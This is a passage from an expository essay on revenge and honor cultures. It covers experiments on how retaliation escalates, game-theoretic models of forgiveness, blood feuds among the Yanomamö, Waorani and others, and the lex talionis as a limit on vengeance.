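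Homicide rates by race of offender depend on arrests, so they miss unsolved killings. Grosjean says that earlier studies, which looked separately at herding country, particular groups of settlers and forms of social organization, struggled to find a robust link between any of these and southern homicide. Her own result depends on combining settlement with weak institutions. This is closer to what Nisbett and Cohen proposed, but it also gave her more ways to find a pattern.

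### Street codes

If weak protection gives rise to honor cultures, they should also develop where nobody keeps animals. The sociologist Elijah Anderson described such a case in *Code of the Street* (1999), based on years of fieldwork in Philadelphia. In the poor, mostly black neighborhoods he studied, many people didn't trust the police to protect them, so their safety depended on seeming ready to fight. Holding someone's gaze for too long could count as a challenge. Parents who disliked this code still taught their children to follow it, because a child who looked like an easy victim would attract more trouble.

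Young men there could steal a jacket or a pair of sneakers as easily as a thief could steal a sheep. They could also gain respect by taking these things or by facing down someone others feared. A reputation for toughness could therefore attract challenges as well as deter them, much as a quick temper can attract people who benefit from provoking it.

Grosjean mentions similar norms in the Italian mafia and among the Chinese who worked in San Francisco's vice industry. People in illegal trades have as much reason as herders to enforce their own claims, since they generally can't ask a court to do it. Law is weak or absent in all these cases, but only some involve herding, so herding is probably just one of several ways people come to need a reputation for revenge.

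### Why honor outlasts the herds

Few white southerners now keep herds, and none live on a lawless frontier. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the norms no longer depend on the conditions that produced them, because living up to them is now part of what people expect of a man.

Suppose, for example, that a fight does a man 3 units of harm on average, including the risk of injury and jail, and that he would suffer 5 units if all his neighbors despised him for backing down. If the harm from their contempt is proportional to how many of them feel it, he will fight whenever more than 60 percent would despise him. This is true even if there are no thieves left to deter, and no one can safely abandon the norm alone even if everyone would prefer to live without it.

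The norm could persist even after most people have privately stopped believing in it, because a man acts on what he thinks his neighbors believe. The insulted students at Michigan, for example, were only guessing that the witness respected them less.

Families and institutions also sustain the norm. White southerners are more likely to say that a bullied child should fight back. H. C. Brearley claimed in 1934 that in much of the South a jury would not convict a killer if the victim had insulted him and ignored a warning to take back the insult. In field experiments in the 1990s, Cohen and Nisbett found that southern employers and newspapers were more sympathetic than northern ones to people who had used violence to defend their honor.

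In the example, the norm collapses if the cost of a fight rises above 5, because fighting would then be worse than facing everyone's contempt. A state could raise the cost that high by reliably jailing people for fighting. Grosjean's findings fit this. The link between Scots-Irish settlement and homicide was much stronger at the beginning of the 20th century, and it has weakened steadily since the early 1980s as southern institutions have become more like northern ones. Among southerners of Scots-Irish descent, older people hold honor values more strongly than younger people do.

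### What honor costs

Honor also makes people more careful not to give offense. When they had not been insulted, the southerners at Michigan were more polite than the northerners, stepping aside for the large man when he was nine feet away rather than about six. Cohen and colleagues think southern politeness may be a way of avoiding conflict. This is some of the best evidence that a readiness to retaliate affects how people treat one another before any offense has occurred.

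But when politeness fails, neither side can easily back down. Cohen and colleagues quote a Dallas detective who had investigated killings that began with arguments over a ten-cent song on a jukebox and a one-dollar gambling debt. Honor cultures may also harm mental health. Pacific Standard's *Honor* describes a 2011 study that found higher rates of suicide and depression, but fewer antidepressant prescriptions, in American states with a culture of honor. However, comparisons between states can't show that honor was the cause.

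Homicide rates count only the cases where deterrence failed, so they can't show whether honor is worthwhile overall. That would also require counting the thefts and insults that honor prevented, which nobody has done. Grosjean's robbery figures provide a rough check. If a reputation for violence still protected property, one might expect fewer robberies in the southern counties where the Scots-Irish settled, but she finds no clear sign of this. Modern robbers may know little about their victims' reputations, so honor may have protected herds much better than it now protects people from robbery. A southerner today may still have good reason to answer an insult, but mostly because of what his neighbors would think if he didn't.

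## Why retaliation escalates

An argument over a ten-cent song can end in a killing only if somebody answers an offense with a larger one. Even two people who only want to get even can do each other more and more harm, and one misunderstanding can keep them retaliating for a long time. The commitment theory accounts for escalation in *R*, the harm an avenger suffers from taking revenge, including whatever the other side does in return.

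### Victims and perpetrators measure harm differently

Victims tend to judge a harm as larger than its perpetrators do, a difference known as the magnitude gap. In *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990) collected people's stories about being angered and about angering someone else. Perpetrators generally described their actions as understandable, while victims described them as arbitrary or senseless. Victims also wrote about continuing harm and grievance. Perpetrators tended to treat the incident as isolated and over.

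These stories were about different events, so the perpetrators may have picked milder ones. In *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories* (1997), participants all read the same story. When retelling it, those who identified with the victim and those who identified with the perpetrator distorted it about equally, and more than a control group did, mostly by leaving out facts that didn't suit them. Those who identified with the perpetrator embellished the mitigating circumstances and left out facts that made the offense look serious. Those who identified with the victim dwelt on how bad the offense was and played down anything good the perpetrator had done.

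The gap between perpetrators' and victims' views can be fairly modest when both judge the same event. In *I and My Friends are Good People*, a study of rudeness, people who imagined behaving rudely rated the act more favorably than people who imagined being the target (4.52 against 3.74, *d* = 0.39). If you picked one person from each group at random, the imagined victim would take the harsher view roughly six times in ten. The imagined perpetrators also thought the cause of their behavior was more temporary than the imagined victims did.

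*Is the victim-perpetrator asymmetry stronger in situations where blame is being assigned?* (McCarthy, Rivers and colleagues, 2022) tested whether victims and perpetrators disagree more about harm when blame is at stake. The researchers told half the participants that the goal was to determine who was more to blame. This made no difference to the gap between the two sides' accounts, either when the researchers assigned people a side in a written story or when people recalled real events. If people exaggerated or minimized harm just to win the argument, one would expect the gap to widen. The instruction may have been too weak to matter, but the result suggests that many people sincerely believe their own version, which would make them harder to talk out of it.

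In revenge, each person is the victim of one harm and the perpetrator of another. In *Your act is worse than mine*, Elshout, Nelissen and van Beest (2017) asked avengers and targets of revenge to rate both acts, and compared their answers with independent ratings. Both groups believed that the other person's act was worse than their own, and their tendency to choose events that favored them only partly explained this. An exchange that an outsider would consider even can therefore leave both people thinking they are still owed something.

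Avengers don't necessarily take as much revenge as they think the offense justifies. The Dutch avengers whom Elshout and colleagues surveyed thought the offense was worse than their own revenge, so most of them seem to have settled for less than they thought they were owed. Outsiders rated the two as equal, but they had only the avengers' descriptions, which probably leave things out. Violence was also more common among the acts of revenge (22 cases, 12.8 percent) than among the offenses (12 cases, 6.9 percent), but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

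In these cases the risk of escalation comes more from the target of the retaliation. He suffers roughly as much harm as he caused, but he thinks it was far more and now has a grievance of his own.

### Pressing harder than you mean to

People also overshoot when they try to match a simple push. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers. Each person rested his left index finger in a mold, under a force sensor. A motor first pressed one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of five nickels. That person then pressed the other's finger for three seconds, and the other pressed back. The researchers told each person to use the same force he had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

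The force grew in every pair, by an average of 38 percent a turn. After eight turns, this gives

0.25 × 1.38⁸ ≈ 3.3 newtons,

which is 13 times the original force and agrees well with the average increase of 3.2 newtons that Shergill and colleagues report. The error on each turn doesn't have to be large. Someone who feels his own push at 72 percent of its real strength will press 38 percent too hard.

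To find out why this happens, the researchers tested another 12 people one at a time. A motor pressed on a finger of each person's left hand, and the person then tried to reproduce the force by pressing on that finger with their right hand. People consistently pressed too hard, but they were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor.

This happens because people feel their own actions less. When someone moves, his brain uses a copy of the command it sends to his muscles to predict what he is about to feel. The prediction helps him prepare for the movement's effects. *Predicting the Consequences of Our Own Actions* (Blakemore, Goodbody and Wolpert, 1998) describes how someone who pushes with one hand on an object held in the other adjusts his grip in anticipation. The brain also subtracts part of the predicted sensation, so touches from outside stand out more. Shergill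 and colleagues estimate that a force feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves. The brain doesn't make its normal prediction with the joystick, because it is unusual for a motor to turn the hand's movement into a force on the finger.

So when two children each insist that the other hit harder, both may be honestly reporting what they felt. The argument has a small gap, because people in the second experiment felt their push on a resting finger, while people in the pairs felt it only in the finger doing the pressing. Shergill and colleagues rely on earlier studies to show that moving fingers are also less sensitive. A more important limit is that the mechanism applies only to forces people feel themselves applying. It can't explain why someone goes too far in spreading a rumor or burning down a barn, though retaliation would grow in the same way whenever people consistently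 underestimated the harm they did.

### Taking and giving

How a harmful act looks can also provoke a larger response than its effects would justify. Keysar and colleagues ran five experiments with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money (*Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*, 2008). According to Scientific American, some dictators started with $100 and gave part of it to their partner, while others started with nothing and took part of their partner's $100. Keysar told the magazine that people see someone who gives them $50 as more generous than someone who takes $30, although the taker leaves them with $70.

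When the partners could respond, they repaid giving with similar generosity. They responded more selfishly to taking, even when it had left them with the same amount as giving did, and taking tended to escalate. Further results showed that this wasn't due to the difference between gaining and losing money. *An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity* cites a similar finding by Offerman (2002), in which people were more likely to lower someone's payoff in response to bad intentions than to raise it in response to good ones.

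If people repay favors equally but repay injuries with something extra, bad relations worsen faster than good ones improve. The same asymmetry can turn an attempt to put things right into a new offense. A man who takes back his stolen sheep restores the original position, but the thief, who has come to think of the sheep as his, may think he is being robbed.

### How one mistake keeps people retaliating

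Retaliation can do lasting damage even if it is always proportionate. Suppose Ruth and Sam play a game of many rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's previous move.

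As long as neither makes a mistake, Ruth and Sam both get 3 every round. If Ruth defects by accident, Sam copies her defection in the next round, while she copies his earlier cooperation. Ruth retaliates in the round after that, and they keep taking turns defecting, so each alternates between 5 and 0 and averages 2.5 per round.

Only another mistake can end this. If the player who was about to retaliate cooperates instead, they are back at peace. If the player who was about to cooperate defects instead, they both defect every round and get 1 each, until a further mistake returns them to taking turns. Each mistake therefore either starts the alternation or ends it, so over a long game they spend half the rounds alternating. The alternation is equally likely to end in peace or in mutual defection, so they spend a quarter of the rounds in each. On average each player gets

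½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

This long-run average doesn't depend on how often players make mistakes. Players who slip once in a thousand rounds also average 2.25, because they rarely start a quarrel but take as long to get out of one as they took to get into it. Being more careful therefore helps only if the relationship is short.

The standard remedy is to forgive some defections. If each player forgives a defection with probability *g*, and so retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, a mistake leads on average to (1 − *g*)/*g* acts of retaliation before the players make peace.

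Too much forgiveness invites cheating. Suppose that Ruth defects once on purpose and then goes back to cooperating. She gains 2, because she gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round, Sam retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, and she then gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

2 ≤ 3(1 − *g*),

which means that *g* can't exceed one third. If Ruth defects every time, she averages 1 + 4*g*, which is less than 3 until *g* reaches one half. Occasional cheating therefore sets the tighter limit.

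| Share of defections forgiven | Acts of retaliation after a mistake | Average payoff if players err 1% of the time | Gain from cheating once | Average payoff from always defecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No end until another mistake | 2.25 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| One in ten | 9 | 2.91 | −0.7 | 1.4 |
| One in three | 2 | 2.97 | 0 | 2.3 |
| One in two | 1 | 2.98 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| All | 0 | 2.99 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

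The last two columns leave out mistakes. A little forgiveness brings most of the benefit. Forgiving one defection in three instead of one in ten adds only 0.06 when people err 1 percent of the time, though it adds about 0.22 when they err 10 percent of the time. One in three is therefore better thought of as a maximum, and people who seldom make mistakes lose little by staying well below it. The maximum is lower if the relationship might end. With a 90 percent chance of another round, it is about one defection in four.

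Tit-for-tat players always hit back with the same force, unlike the people in the finger experiment. Suppose that each act of retaliation is 38 percent larger than the last, and that each side still forgives one blow in three. The expected size of each act is then 1.38 × ⅔, or 0.92, times that of the one before. The retaliation that follows a single mistake adds up, on average, to 11.5 times the original harm, compared with twice the harm under exact matching. If people forgave only one blow in four, the expected total would have no limit. Most quarrels would still end quickly, and only about 10 percent would reach an eighth act of retaliation, but that act would be 13 times as large as the original harm.

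### Who began it

Ruth and Sam's quarrel could also end if Ruth, who made the mistake, accepted Sam's retaliation without retaliating again. But they would have to agree that the mistake was hers, and people in a quarrel often disagree about who was at fault.

Baumeister and colleagues suggest that the disagreement could arise when a victim holds back his anger through a series of provocations and then responds to all of them at once. The perpetrator notices only the latest provocation and thinks the response is an overreaction. Suppose a driver blocks his neighbor's garage six times and the neighbor says nothing. The seventh time, the neighbor slashes the driver's tires. If each blocked garage counts as 1 and the tires count as 7, the neighbor thinks they are even, but the driver thinks he has suffered 7 in return for 1. If the driver then takes revenge for the extra 6, the neighbor sees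 an unprovoked attack.

After an act of revenge, each person can tell the story as starting with something the other did, and each sees his own acts as responses. Delay makes this more likely. Nearly half of the Dutch avengers waited at least a week. If the offender regards his offense as over, as the perpetrators in Baumeister's research tended to, late revenge looks to him like the start of a new conflict.

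Baumeister and colleagues reported several findings that fit this account, but they didn't compare both sides' versions of the same quarrel. Staying silent would be a poor deterrent in any case, because a driver who blocks a neighbor's garage six times without hearing a complaint learns that doing so has no consequences. Forgiveness has a practical advantage over contrition here, because either side can offer it without settling who was at fault.

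### Why selection has not removed the excess

The usual explanation for why people evolved to overshoot rather than match the harm exactly, even though overshooting makes quarrels much worse, is that excess deters better. Offenders often escape revenge, and the less likely revenge is, the harsher it has to be to deter them, just as the fine for a theft must be larger when the theft is hard to detect. Other people are also more likely to notice and remember a fierce response. In Friedman and Singh's game, the avenger inflicts twice the loss she suffered, but the game ends there, so the betrayer cannot retaliate.

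Allowing him to answer makes excess less attractive. Suppose again that each side lets one blow in three pass. An avenger who matches exactly can expect to suffer counter-revenge worth 0.8 times the original harm. If he overshoots by 38 percent and his opponent only matches what he receives, this rises to 1.6. Including the offense itself, each attack now costs him 2.6 instead of 1.8, so he has to suffer about 30 percent fewer attacks than an exact matcher to do equally well. If his opponent overshoots too, he has to suffer 72 percent fewer. (Where relatives answer for one another's acts, some of this harm falls on them instead.)

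Whether excess can deter that many more attacks depends on what offenders stand to gain. Suppose their gains are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and they think only about the first act of revenge. If opponents only match, overshooting is worthwhile when the maximum gain is no more than about 1.5 times the harm the offense causes. If opponents overshoot as well, the maximum has to be about equal to the harm. The argument could work for theft, since a thief rarely gains more than his victim loses, but it works less well for offenses where the offender gains far more than the victim loses.

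The psychological evidence gives little support to the idea that revenge evolved to be excessive. If it had, outsiders should judge revenge to be more severe than the offense, but the Dutch raters didn't. Elshout and colleagues warn that overly severe punishment may provoke retaliation instead of preventing another offense. Their warning is about the punished offender, and excess might still deter other people. None of these studies compared how often people attack those known for excessive revenge with how often they attack those known for revenge that matches the offense.

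Deterrence is a weaker explanation for the finger experiments. People pressed too hard even on their own fingers, when there was nobody to deter, and they were more accurate with a joystick. The extra force looks like a side effect of a system that helps people notice touches they didn't cause. That system is constantly useful, so selection could easily have kept it even if it made occasional fights worse.

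The magnitude gap doesn't look designed for deterrence either. Victims who exaggerate the harm done to them may be more frightening, but perpetrators also minimize the harm they have done, and that doesn't deter anyone. If anything, it makes perpetrators less willing to accept that they deserved the revenge.

The response to taking fits the deterrence argument best, because harsher treatment of takers gives people a reason not to take. Keysar's participants were harsher toward takers than toward givers, even when both left them with the same amount. But the extra harshness deters taking only if takers recognize it as punishment for taking. If they see it as a new injury, they have a reason to retaliate.

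## Blood feuds and whether avengers do better

A feud is a series of retaliatory attacks between groups whose members are held responsible for one another's acts. A man may have to avenge a cousin he hardly knew by killing someone who never met either of them. Researchers who study feuds have come closest to testing whether revenge benefits avengers, because some of them have counted avengers' wives and children.

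### How a quarrel becomes a feud

The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon spent 23 years studying the Yanomamö, who live in the forests of southern Venezuela and northern Brazil. In *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988), he describes 12 villages with 1,394 people and no judges or formal laws. Most fights began over sex or marriage. They escalated in stages, from shouting matches and chest-pounding duels to clubs, axes and machetes, and finally to bows and arrows. Men meant to kill only at the last stage. If someone died, the village split in two and the halves began raiding each other.

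The victim's close relatives took revenge. A party of 10 to 20 men walked for as long as five days, ambushed someone at dawn and ran. Before setting out, they made an effigy of the man they most wanted to kill, but they usually shot the first man they met. Nobody had to go, and some men dropped out on the way, claiming to be sick or to have stepped on a thorn. If a man did this often, the others called him a coward and showed more sexual interest in his wife.

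Yanomamö feuds could last for many years. In January 1965, raiders killed the headman of a small village. The villagers stored his ashes in gourds, and the women drank some of them before each revenge raid to strengthen the raiders' resolve. Ten years later, several gourds were left, and the men were still raiding the group that had killed him, which by then lived nearly four days' walk away.

Some societies have strict rules for blood feuds. Christopher Boehm's *Blood Revenge* (1984) describes feuds in tribal Montenegro, where any grown man of the killer's clan was a legitimate target but women were not. The clans counted their dead, and when they wanted peace, arbitrators compared the losses and set a payment for the difference.

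### Why relatives have to answer for a killing

Holding a whole group liable can prevent violence if the group can control its members. A hothead's brothers have a reason to stop him if they might be killed for what he does, and they know his temper better than outsiders do. A killer also can't prevent retaliation against his family by hiding which brother did it.

*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* reports that in many societies with blood revenge, the victim's family may retaliate even if the killing was an accident or self-defense. In *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak argue that revenge evolved to raise an offender's welfare tradeoff ratio, which is how much weight he gives the victim's welfare relative to his own when the two conflict. An accident reveals nothing about that ratio, so on this account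 it shouldn't call for revenge. These societies may ignore intent because every killer would claim an accident if accidents were excused.

However, group liability also shifts risk from the killer to the men around him. Chagnon's tables cover 380 men aged 20 or over, or about 32 per village. If raiders shoot the first man they meet, and he is equally likely to be any of the 32, the killer has about a 3 percent chance of being the victim. The threat of revenge then deters him only if the other 31 men hold him back, but the Yanomamö admired men who avenged their kin. Group liability also moves part of *R*, the avenger's own loss from taking revenge, onto his relatives.

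Revenge also pulls in people who had no quarrel. One Yanomamö man's wife was grieving for her sister, whom people from a distant village had killed, so he led a raid on that village and killed its headman. The village had never harmed him or his blood relatives. But a man with close relatives in an enemy village could refuse to join raids against it without disgrace. If his neighbors killed one of those relatives, he might desert his wife and rejoin his old village to take revenge on them.

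Chagnon thinks villages retaliate more readily when their members are closely related, because men take the risk only with plenty of support. Of the eleven men who had taken part in ten or more killings, eight came from one village of 164 people, almost all of whom were related to at least three quarters of the others. One village is not much evidence, but in 1965 Keith and Charlotte Otterbein compared 50 societies and also found that feuding was more common where related men lived near one another. This fits the idea that feuds need a group able to organize revenge, though such groups should also be better at restraining their own members.

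### Whether Yanomamö killers had more children

A Yanomamö man who killed someone went through a purification ritual and became known as an *unokai*. Everyone who had shot an arrow into the victim had to do this, so a single death could produce several unokais, and in one case it produced 15. Chagnon compared 137 living unokais with 243 other men:

| Age | Unokais | Average wives | Average children | Other men | Average wives | Average children |
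| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20–24 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 78 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 0.93 | 1.57 | 58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 1.14 | 2.83 | 61 | 0.97 | 2.02 |
| Over 40 | 75 | 2.09 | 6.99 | 46 | 1.17 | 4.19 |
| All | 137 | 1.63 | 4.91 | 243 | 0.63 | 1.56 |

(Chagnon prints 1.59 for the last figure, but his totals give 1.56.)

The bottom row is the source of the famous claim that killers had three times as many children. These overall averages are misleading because older men have had more time both to kill and to have children, and about a third of the other men were under 25, while hardly any of the unokais were. The blog Singing to the Plants (2009) raises the problem of age but wrongly says that Chagnon didn't separate men by age. If unokais had fathered children at the same rate as other men in their age group, they would have averaged 3.0. They actually averaged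 4.9, or 1.6 times as many. The same calculation for wives also gives 1.6, so the extra children seem to have come from having more wives.

Ferguson (2015), in *History, explanation, and war among the Yanomami*, argues that Chagnon's data show no reproductive advantage for killers. According to Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare*, he objects that killers tend to be older and are more likely to be headmen, who usually have more wives and children. Age could still affect the comparison among men over 40, since that group has no upper age limit. Headmen could also affect it, since every headman in the study was an unokai. If the 75 older unokais included one headman from each of the 12 villages, those headmen would need to have averaged about 22 children each to account for the whole difference in that age group. With two per village, they would need to have averaged about 13, which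 is possible for men with several wives.

Traditions of Conflict replies that leaving headmen out would bias the comparison. If killing helps a man become headman, the family he has as a result is one of the benefits of killing. But if men become headmen for other reasons, such as coming from a large family, and then have to lead raids, headmen should be left out. Chagnon found that unokais didn't come disproportionately from the largest descent groups. This makes the objection less likely to explain the whole difference, but it doesn't settle how men became headmen.

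The table also leaves out the dead, so if many vengeful men died young, it would overstate the average family size of vengeful men. For this to cancel a 1.6-fold advantage, vengeful men would have to be about 38 percent less likely than others to live long enough to have a family. That would be a large difference, given that violence caused about 30 percent of deaths among adult men. Chagnon replied that few victims seemed to be unokais. Of 15 people killed recently, four were female and nine of the 11 males were under 30. But he didn't know these men's histories, and a young man who died before he had killed anyone may have been vengeful too.

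If Chagnon is right about the victims, avengers mostly targeted people who had killed nobody. This would help explain how killers lived to have large families, but it would also mean that killers had little to fear personally from their victims' relatives.

Ferguson also doubts that we can learn how people lived in the distant past by studying the Yanomamö. He argues that slave raids, epidemics and competition for steel tools had transformed their society and made it much more violent by the time Chagnon arrived. Even a real advantage for killers in the 1980s may therefore be weak evidence of what natural selection favored among our ancestors.

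### Whether revenge protected anyone

A killer with several wives might have gained them through status or by abducting them, and either could happen even if revenge did not deter attacks. Supporting the commitment theory requires evidence that attackers avoided vengeful people. The Yanomamö told Chagnon that attackers did avoid such people, and that groups known for swift retaliation were attacked less.

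His figures don't confirm this for individuals, since unokais had lost about as many close relatives to violence as other men had. But villages kept splitting, and a man could do little to protect a brother who lived several days away. And if a killer's reputation did protect his village, it protected the other men's families there too, so comparing unokais with other men wouldn't reveal the effect, and comparing villages would be a better test.

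The village that lost its headman in 1965 is a small test of this kind. His death demoralized the villagers so much that they didn't retaliate for about a year. They took refuge with neighboring groups, whose men seduced some of their women and took others by force, correctly expecting that nobody would fight back. The villagers regained their independence after they began raiding. The theory predicts this sort of change in how others behave, but the villagers were also refugees who depended on their hosts, and that alone might have invited abuse.

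### Why Waorani warriors did worse

*Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* (Beckerman et al., 2009) studied a people who may have had the highest homicide rate known to anthropology. The researchers interviewed 121 elders and collected complete raiding histories for 95 warriors. They included men who had died and ranked the warriors by number of raids joined, which avoids some of the problems with Chagnon's comparison.

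According to Penn State, the more aggressive warriors had no more wives or children than milder men, and fewer of their children survived to reproductive age. Singing to the Plants reports that this pattern held in every age group.

Beckerman and colleagues suggest that the spacing of raids explains the difference between the two peoples. Yanomamö warriors had peaceful intervals in which to marry and raise children. They write that the Waorani had "no tradition of standing down" and tried to eliminate the other side. Fighting this way would also make revenge a poor deterrent. A threat to retaliate gives an enemy a reason to hold back only if he expects to be left alone when he does; otherwise, he may as well strike first.

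Beckerman and other researchers met in 2011 to plan further analysis, and SAR's *Waorani Warfare* lists some of their concerns about the Waorani results. Two men had killed far more people than any of the others, so they might have strongly influenced the results. The first analysis also left out raids on outsiders, which could make up 20 to 25 percent of the data, and measured aggression only by the number of raids. A later project, described by the University of Utah, reduced 550 reports of raids between 1917 and 1970 to 49 separate raids involving 81 people.

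Those two men may still be informative, because a comparison limited to living men would have missed them. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that they joined or set off the vast majority of Waorani raids until other Waorani killed them in revenge.

Evidence from other societies is mixed as well. Glowacki and Wrangham (2014), in *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, studied the Nyangatom, herders along the border between Ethiopia and South Sudan. Among 91 younger men, those who joined more raids had no more wives or children than the others. Among 29 elders, the 11 whom other elders remembered as prolific raiders had more of both. A young raider has to give captured animals to older relatives, but he can claim livestock from them later, when he needs it to marry. However, these men raided mainly to get cattle, so their success is weak evidence about revenge.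 Elders may also be more likely to remember a man as a prolific raider if he later became important. Glowacki and Wrangham also cite a study of the Ache of Paraguay, in which killers' children were more likely to survive.

McCullough and colleagues cite Chagnon's findings as a sign that punishing others may increase reproductive success, and Beckerman's as evidence against it. They take no position on whether the revenge system they propose also evolved for conflicts between groups. That seems wise, because a man who joins a raid may be angry about a death, afraid of ridicule or hoping for a wife, and researchers can't tell these motives apart by counting his children.

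### Feuds among gangs and in Pakistan

Groups other than families also feud. The sociologist Andrew Papachristos (2009) studied gang killings in Chicago as a network in which each killing linked the killer's gang to the victim's. He found that these killings created lasting patterns of conflict that didn't depend on any particular member's motives. Violence spread as gangs responded to one another's attacks and tried to establish dominance. As in a Yanomamö village, a man could acquire enemies by joining the group.

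In Pakistan's tribal areas, avengers also face pressure from the people around them. Asif, Muhammad and Light (2025), who interviewed students from the region for *The Howard Journal of Crime and Justice*, found that family, friends and even opponents used taunts about honor, called *paighor*, to push a man toward revenge. Taking revenge showed the community that he deserved respect. Alam, Ullah and Ahmad (2020), in *The Psycho-social Determinants of Revenge and its Association with Feuds*, likewise describe revenge in the Afridi tribe as mostly a way of saving face. These accounts suggest that a man's anger doesn't have to last until he gets his revenge, because other people will keep reminding him, though opponents who taunt him clearly aren't deterred by the threat of it.

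The same pressure can help armed groups find recruits. A rebel risks his life for political changes that would also benefit people who stayed at home, so most people have a reason to let others fight. The Modern War Institute argues that a duty to avenge makes refusing to fight much harder. Aslan, Siroky and Colombo report that about two thirds of civil wars in the past fifty years took place in countries where customs of honor and retaliation regulate social life. This alone doesn't show that such customs make war more likely, since we would also need to know how many peaceful countries have them.

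Chaudhary, in *Blood Revenge, Pushtoons and Islam in Chilas, Gilgit-Baltistan*, thinks economic development will eventually do more than anything else to end blood feuds in this part of northern Pakistan, though it may at first raise the murder rate by making Kalashnikovs easier to get. Akram, in *Breaking the Cycle of Centuries-old Violence*, found that feuds in the Afghan province of Khost seem to have declined in recent decades as cultural norms changed.

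Some people caught up in feuds want the state to end the feuding. In 1987, Chagnon met a young Yanomamö man who had learned about police and laws while training as a nurse in the territorial capital. Many of his close relatives had died violently, and others had killed in revenge. He had gone to the governor to ask for law and police so that his people would no longer have to fight wars of revenge and live in constant fear.

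## Equal retaliation, blood money and courts as limits on revenge

Long before there were police, people limited feuds by capping what an avenger could take or by paying him not to retaliate. Courts later took over the decision of whether and how to punish.

### An eye for an eye

The lex talionis is the rule that retaliation may equal the original injury but not exceed it. Under laws 196 and 197 of Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon in the 18th century BCE, a man who put out another man's eye lost his own, and a man who broke another's bone had his own broken (Washtenaw Community College, *Code of Hammurabi*). The same rule appears in the biblical book of Exodus as "life for life, eye for eye, tooth for tooth," and also covers hands, feet, burns, wounds and bruises.

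The rule of an eye for an eye usefully limits revenge, though it sounds brutal. Victims and offenders can both see that an eye is missing, whereas they can argue endlessly about how bad an insult was.

Limiting the size of retaliation doesn't end a quarrel by itself, since two families could keep taking an eye for an eye. Both sides also have to agree that equal retaliation ends the quarrel. In the earlier example, where each side let one blow in three pass, someone who retaliated equally suffered 1.8 times the original harm for each attack. If his retaliation ends the quarrel, he suffers only the original harm, so he could be attacked 80 percent more often and be no worse off.

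William Ian Miller, a law professor who studies the Icelandic sagas, argued in his 2006 book *Eye for an Eye* that people in revenge cultures took these limits seriously even without a state to enforce them. In a Salon interview, *The fine art of revenge* (2006), he describes a hot-tempered young man who wants to slaughter the other side. His elders hold him back because they know they will suffer if he goes too far, but they won't let him do nothing either. According to Miller, a man who took less than an eye for his eye was a coward, so the rule set a minimum as well as a maximum.

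The rule of an eye for an eye applied only between social equals. In Hampden-Sydney College's *Excerpts from the Code of Hammurabi*, the penalty for putting out the eye of another man's slave is half the slave's price. In Exodus, a master who destroys his own slave's eye has to set the slave free but does not lose an eye himself.

### What the limit costs

Equal retaliation is often too mild to deter, because it doesn't allow a harsher penalty for offenses that are easy to get away with. An offender who gains 10 from an offense would face a penalty of 10 if caught. If he has a 50 percent chance of getting caught, his expected penalty is only 5, which is less than his gain.

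More generally, let *G* be the offender's gain, *H* the harm to the victim and *p* the chance of getting caught. If the penalty hurts the offender as much as the offense hurt the victim, it deters him only when

*pH* > *G*.

For theft, *G* and *H* are about equal, so equal retaliation fails to deter whenever the thief has any chance of escape. It deters much better when an injury harms the victim far more than it benefits the offender. If a man values blinding a rival at 10 and keeping his own eye at 100, a little more than a 10 percent chance of losing the eye is enough to deter him.

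Exodus requires more than equal repayment for theft. A man who steals a sheep and slaughters or sells it has to give back four, and for an ox he has to give back five. Stealing a sheep then stops being profitable once the thief has more than a one in four chance of getting caught. Deterrence may not have been the rule's purpose, but if the thief had to give back only one sheep, stealing would be profitable on average unless he was certain to be caught.

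A penalty that matches the harm also leaves failed attempts unpunished. In *Eye for an Eye*, a review of the book of the same name, the philosopher Murphy (2006) asks why modern courts punish a murderer more than someone whose gun jammed, who is just as malicious and probably just as dangerous. Murphy thinks the best explanation may be that when an attempt fails, nobody has suffered anything to get even for. If he is right, courts still follow the lex talionis when they punish failed attempts, even though it deters them badly.

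### Whether anyone lost an eye

Scholars disagree about whether people applied these rules literally. The rabbis of the Talmud read the passage in Exodus as requiring payment in money. The Book of Numbers forbids anyone to accept a ransom for the life of a murderer, which suggests that people did accept ransoms for lesser injuries.

Miller treats "an eye for an eye" as the opening position in a negotiation. When you put out my eye, I gain a right to yours, and you will want to buy it back. The rule makes you imagine the injury as your own. In the Salon interview, he imagines an insurance company valuing an eye at $100,000. The victim would never have sold his eye for that, and with a claim on the offender's eye he can start the bargaining at $5 million.

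Scholar's Stage's *Vengeance As Justice* quotes an example that Miller took from an Icelandic saga. Some Norwegian merchants cut off the hand of a man called Skæring and agreed to let an Icelander, Gudmund, decide what they owed. He and a cousin set the price at thirty hundreds, which was as much as many killers paid for a man's life. When the merchants objected, Gudmund offered to pay Skæring the money himself, then choose a merchant of similar standing and cut off that man's hand, for which the other merchants could pay as little compensation as they liked. The merchants immediately paid the original sum.

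A reviewer quoted by Cambridge University Press, which published Miller's book, credits him with showing that people often meant the rule literally. The bargaining requires this. Gudmund's offer worked because the merchants believed he would do it. If nobody had ever lost a hand this way, they could have assumed he was bluffing. But a saga is a story as well as a record, and real negotiations may have been less tidy.

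### How blood money works

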